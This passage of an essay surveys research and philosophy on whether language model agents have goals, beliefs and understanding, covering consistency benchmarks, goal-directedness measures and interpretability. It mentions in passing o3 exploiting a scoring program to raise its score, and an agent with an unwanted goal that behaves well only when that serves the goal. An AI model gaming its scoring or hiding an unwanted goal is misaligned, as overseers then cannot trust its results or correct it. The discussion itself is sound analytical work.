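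"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 27% of examples and failed about 40% of the time when it had to produce or edit one. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

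Some models also gave inconsistent answers. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether that answer was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Reasoning may remove much of this inconsistency, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. The psychology questions used Reddit posts in which strangers describe things like quarrels, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might not spot it in such a post. The rhyming mistake is more convincing, because it is hard to imagine a person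 making it and then immediately recognising it.

### Four versions of an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. There are 136 sets of four questions. The questions in a set test the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. A model gets full credit for a set only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each question.

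| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model that is right 99% of the time has only an 85% chance of being right 16 times in a row. A model without the necessary skill should fail all four versions, but failing one version made the leading models only slightly more likely to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues conclude that models seldom lack the skill.

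But the errors were partly systematic. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and models from different companies tended to fail the same version of a problem. In one set of four versions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few errors. Whatever method the models used on those three evidently didn't work for every version of the problem.

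Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most of the failures don't show that a model misunderstood the question. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, which looks more like reliance on surface patterns.

The study doesn't show that people are more consistent, because Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or on repeated attempts. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the single-try average of the 12 best models. If they had the same chance of error on every answer, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one of the models used during development had failed it, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

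## Is it right to attribute goals and understanding to these agents?

Kelly and colleagues counted how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly. No such count can settle whether the model understood the question, because people disagree about what understanding requires. They also disagree about what it takes to have a goal. METR's evidence that o3 had the goal of getting a high score will convince someone who thinks a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, but not someone who thinks only a being with a mind can have goals.

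### A library or a librarian?

Some researchers see a language model as a cultural technology, like a printing press or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without adding to it. On this view, a model isn't the kind of thing that has goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the view bibliotechnism. Models do write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. They see a more serious problem for bibliotechnism in what they call novel reference. If a model makes up a name for something new, the name can't get its meaning from earlier human use. GPT-6 Astra seems to have made up such a name when it wrote patrol_solver.py to deal with moving guards.

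Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of the library view could reply that the people who read the text supply the reference. This is less convincing for an agent, because its harness can run the program without anyone reading it.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model can't have goals because all it does is predict the next word. The argument treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured mice that left more offspring, but that doesn't fully describe what a mouse is doing when it looks for cheese. The argument also leaves out the later training that developers add for other purposes.

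### Goals as predictions

Dennett's intentional stance lets an observer attribute goals to a model without first deciding what the model is. The observer treats it as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, even if they know nothing about a bear's brain. Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald define it, goes further and holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

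Describing an agent by its goals is useful because it summarises a lot of behaviour in a few words and makes predictions that could turn out false. "o3 is after a high score" covers all the exploits that METR saw, and implies that o3 would look for another if the one it was using were blocked. A list of the commands it ran would not support that prediction. Chalmers (2025) makes a similar argument in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation may predict an AI system's actions better, but thinks it would be hard for people to follow, would not tell them why the system acted, and could miss generalisations.

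A description that doesn't attribute goals or understanding to a model sometimes works better. *Tools agents and sycophantic things* discusses a model that makes up a citation. From the intentional stance, the model is guessing, as a person might when they have no good answer and don't want to admit it. From the design stance, which explains a system by how its makers produced it, the model makes up the citation because similar responses reduced its error during training. The first description may help a user who wants to talk the model out of guessing, while the second may help a developer who wants to retrain it.

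Critics say the intentional stance attributes goals too freely, since even a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 70 degrees. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures could have attitudes on the interpretationist view, and they stress that attitudes don't require consciousness or intelligence. Chalmers also grants the thermostat a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. But if even a thermostat has a goal, we learn very little from being told that an agent has one. It is more useful to know how strongly the agent's behaviour supports attributing a goal to it.

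### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

E[log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)]

Here a is the action the agent takes, and p(a) is the probability an observer would assign to that action if they assumed the agent pursues the goal. The observer may assume whatever level of skill fits best, but must otherwise treat the agent's choices as random.

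Suppose an agent has four possible actions, only one of which serves the goal, and takes that one 90% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. The best prediction gives the goal-serving action a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the remaining three, or about 0.033 each.
2. The average logarithm of this prediction is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.033 = −0.63.
3. A random guess gives every action 0.25, so its average logarithm is −2.
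4. The difference is 1.37 bits per choice.

An agent that always took the goal-serving action would score 2 bits, and one that chose at random would score 0. The bits measure evidence. Nine goal-serving choices out of ten would be more than 10,000 times as likely from an agent pursuing the goal as from one choosing at random. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. But a mouse that always moved away from the cheese would score the full 1 bit, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour perfectly. The researchers suggest giving such a mouse a negative score.

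Unlike GD, this score does not adjust for ability, so a clumsy agent that does its best will score low. The score also falls when a goal is easy. In a small grid world, optimal agents scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target area, because more ways of moving would have reached it by chance.

A bigger weakness is that the score compares the goal only with chance. A rat that presses a lever out of habit also does much better than chance. A lookup table with the same policy as the agent would get the same score.

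In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used an enormous table of this kind as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. His imaginary machine, Blockhead, finds every reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner answer that language models aren't literally Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This is a good reason to think that today's agents are not tables, but it doesn't answer Block's deeper objection that two systems could behave identically even though only one was thinking. An interpretationist has to deny this possibility or admit that something besides behaviour matters.

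An experimenter can often detect a lookup table by changing the situation, since a real table covers only the situations its author foresaw. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might also separate true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour after a change. They leave this for future work, but outcome devaluation is already an intervention of this kind.

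The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter measures. Any agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. If an agent pursues an outcome the experimenter didn't measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

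Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think goal-directedness can't be measured objectively because the result depends too heavily on the observer's choices. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. It would take the same path in every case. Similarly, a sales agent that saves its report may aim to inform the user, to create a file called "report", or to end the task in an accepted way. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well one formal model fits the system.

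Goals are harder to attribute when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Both its rival and an observer have to work out which, and the calculations this requires grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An early concession by a negotiating agent is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent may be following a plan or may not have one.

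An experimenter can rule out many of these goals one at a time, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or making the cheese available only tomorrow. Any remaining goals would lead to different behavior only in situations that nobody has tried, and for many purposes the difference won't matter. Rajcic and Søgaard think that such ambiguities compound outside toy examples. They want researchers to state their assumptions and use the existing measures only where those assumptions fit.

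Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents in realistic simulations with other agents, looking for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without trying to define a goal. This may not avoid the problem, because an agent has to persist at something, so anyone who records persistence has already chosen a candidate goal. They also concede that people's uses of agents keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may soon be out of date.

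### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its actions, because these also depend on what the agent believes. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI whose patients are in effect of five equally common kinds, which it can't tell apart. Treatment A helps kinds 3 and 4, and treatment B helps kinds 1, 2 and 4. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works, so it prescribes B. Only kinds 1 and 4 have good blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

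Nobody has seen how kinds 2, 3 and 5 respond to treatment when their blood pressure is good. The AI's world model must contain some assumption about this, and its past behaviour doesn't reveal which:

| Situation | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 60% | B |
| Second drug, one possible world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second drug, another possible world model | 80% | 40% | A |

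Both world models fit all the training data, and the AI has the same goal in both. An observer who saw the AI switch to A could wrongly conclude that it no longer wanted to help patients.

If the AI's beliefs about its training environment are perfectly accurate, the advantage it expects from B ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points across all the world models that fit the data. If its probability for any event may be wrong by up to 10 points, the range widens to about −55 to +88. The AI may also have learned to pursue a substitute for health. If we know nothing about how the substitute relates to health, the AI's behaviour in training doesn't rule anything out.

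Some questions about what an AI believes cannot be answered by observing its behaviour. On one definition, an AI considers a decision fair to a woman if it believes the outcome for her would have been just as good had she been a man. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so observers can never conclude from behaviour alone that it intended to be unfair.

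Testing the medical AI on patients who take the second drug could help, because Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the AI is known to be competent in more environments. This fits the theorem on general agents, also co-written by Richens, that success at enough different goals reveals an agent's world model. But nobody can test an AI in every situation in advance, and some situations are too dangerous to test. Arghal and colleagues add that an agent with a goal its developers don't want could still behave well whenever doing so served that goal.

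### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Chalmers would look inside the system, using what he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the door is locked. An agent might believe that the door is locked, want it to be locked, or merely suppose that it is while making a plan. These attitudes would lead to different actions, so researchers who find only that the concepts "door" and "locked" are active learn little about what the agent will do. In Chalmers's own example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans".

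His long-term aim is a "thought logger", a program that would read an AI system's internal states and list its attitudes as they change. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The philosopher David Lewis imagined something similar in 1974, when he asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed and wanted. Nobody can know that much about a person, but researchers can come close with an AI system.

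Current methods are better suited to identifying beliefs than goals. Researchers can check a probe's reading of an Othello board against the real board, but they have no independent record of a model's goals. The maze probes found a belief about roughly where the goal square was, rather than a desire to reach it. A model's written reasoning may mention its goals, but Chalmers notes that this reasoning often misrepresents the internal process and probably leaves out important attitudes.

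Probes for beliefs can also detect the wrong thing. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to detect whether a model represented statements as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they had probably learned a surface feature that usually accompanies truth.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that internal evidence can't replace behavioural evidence. Activations are numbers, and researchers need a reason to interpret a pattern of them as a goal rather than a belief. The most natural reason is what the pattern makes the agent do. Chalmers can accept much of this. On many of the theories he draws on, what a state represents depends on both the information it carries and how the system uses it, which interventions like those on Othello-GPT can test.

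Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that agents always have an internal goal that researchers could find. They suggest that a mouse might search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow, and they cite a study in which mice seemed to represent their progress through a task rather than any particular goal. In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and a probe couldn't identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This experiment is weak evidence against Chalmers's programme, because classifying data points is hardly a goal in the sense that matters for agents, and because researchers usually probe activations, which may be easier to read than raw weights.

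### Do language models want anything?

When researchers offer language models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, the models report preferring some to others. Some people have inferred from this that models have human-like values. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests this inference. If a model wants an outcome, it should do better work when good work would help bring that outcome about. The quality of the models' work didn't change when it could help achieve the outcomes they said they preferred, though it did change in response to exhortations, role-play instructions and signs that a task was harmful.

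Lack of ability doesn't easily explain why the models didn't try harder, because the same models could vary the quality of their work when something else prompted them to. They may have doubted that their work would save anyone, which would have left them no reason to try harder. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to check that the models believed the offer.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, without relying on such tests, that models have beliefs and intentions. As Millière and Buckner describe the argument, people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they say that models answer questions too. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so models must have them. This argument depends on taking what people say about models literally, but people also say that a calculator gives the right answer without meaning that it intended to.

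Millière and Buckner also report Butlin's 2025 distinction between being an agent and having desires. For Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Many language model agents arguably meet the first standard, but most receive their goals from designers and so fall short of the second. Mice want food even though evolution gave them their hunger, so where a goal comes from can't be decisive. Coherence seems more important, because an agent that takes on whatever goal the latest message contains has no settled goals of its own.

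It is also unclear what would have the desire. Anthropic gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version trained only to continue text. The model completed a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it didn't want the job itself. The goals of a helpful assistant may belong to a character in the same way. Dung and Thormann (2026) examine whether deception by language models is roleplay of this sort or genuine. They leave open whether any mental states would belong to the model, to one running copy of it or to a single conversation, a question Goldstein and Lederman also discuss.

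Whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing affects how long the goal is likely to last, even though an email the agent sends has the same effect in either case. A character's goal should disappear when new instructions assign a different character, while the model's own goal should remain. An experimenter could distinguish the two by putting an agent in the same situation under several very different personas and seeing which goals persist.

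### Agency by degrees

In 2024, Dung proposed treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, he rates language models low on autonomy because they need a prompt, and low on efficacy because they can't act directly on the physical world. In his view, they are still goal-directed in that they pursue objectives such as accurate text prediction or reward.

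An agent with tools to run commands on a company's servers has more efficacy than a chatbot with the same weights, so the ratings apply to a model and its harness together. Treating a training objective as the goal a model pursues is risky because the two can differ, as they did in Shah and colleagues' game-playing agent.

A person deciding whether to let a system manage a database needs to know how far it acts without supervision and what it can change. Once they have learned both from a set of ratings, calling the system an agent adds little, even if ratings can never settle whether it really is one.

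### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

GPT-4o broke a rhyme scheme that it had just explained correctly. One person may say that it understood the scheme but made a slip, and another that it never understood. If both expect the same mistakes in the next hundred poems and agree about what happens inside the model, they disagree only about the word "understand". But if only one of them expects the mistakes to stop when the model is asked to check its work, they disagree about a fact that an experiment can settle.

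Everybody knows how a thermostat works, so a dispute about whether it has a goal is about the word "goal". Disputes about language model agents can also be about facts, such as whether o3 would stop exploiting a scoring program if the score no longer counted, or whether a map in GPT-OSS-20B's activations guides its moves. Chalmers thinks that "belief" covers several notions, and that arguments over which of them is real belief are at least partly verbal. People can still disagree substantively about which systems have the states that each notion describes.

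In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) lists whether models understand what they are saying and whether they are conscious among the "metaphysical and conceptual questions" that philosophers might help with. Some people use "understand" in a sense that requires being conscious of what a sentence means. When they deny that a model understands, they are making a factual claim, but none of the experiments on mazes, tools or bargaining can test it. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Chalmers thinks that detecting consciousness from a system's internal states might require a scientific theory of how such states give rise to it.
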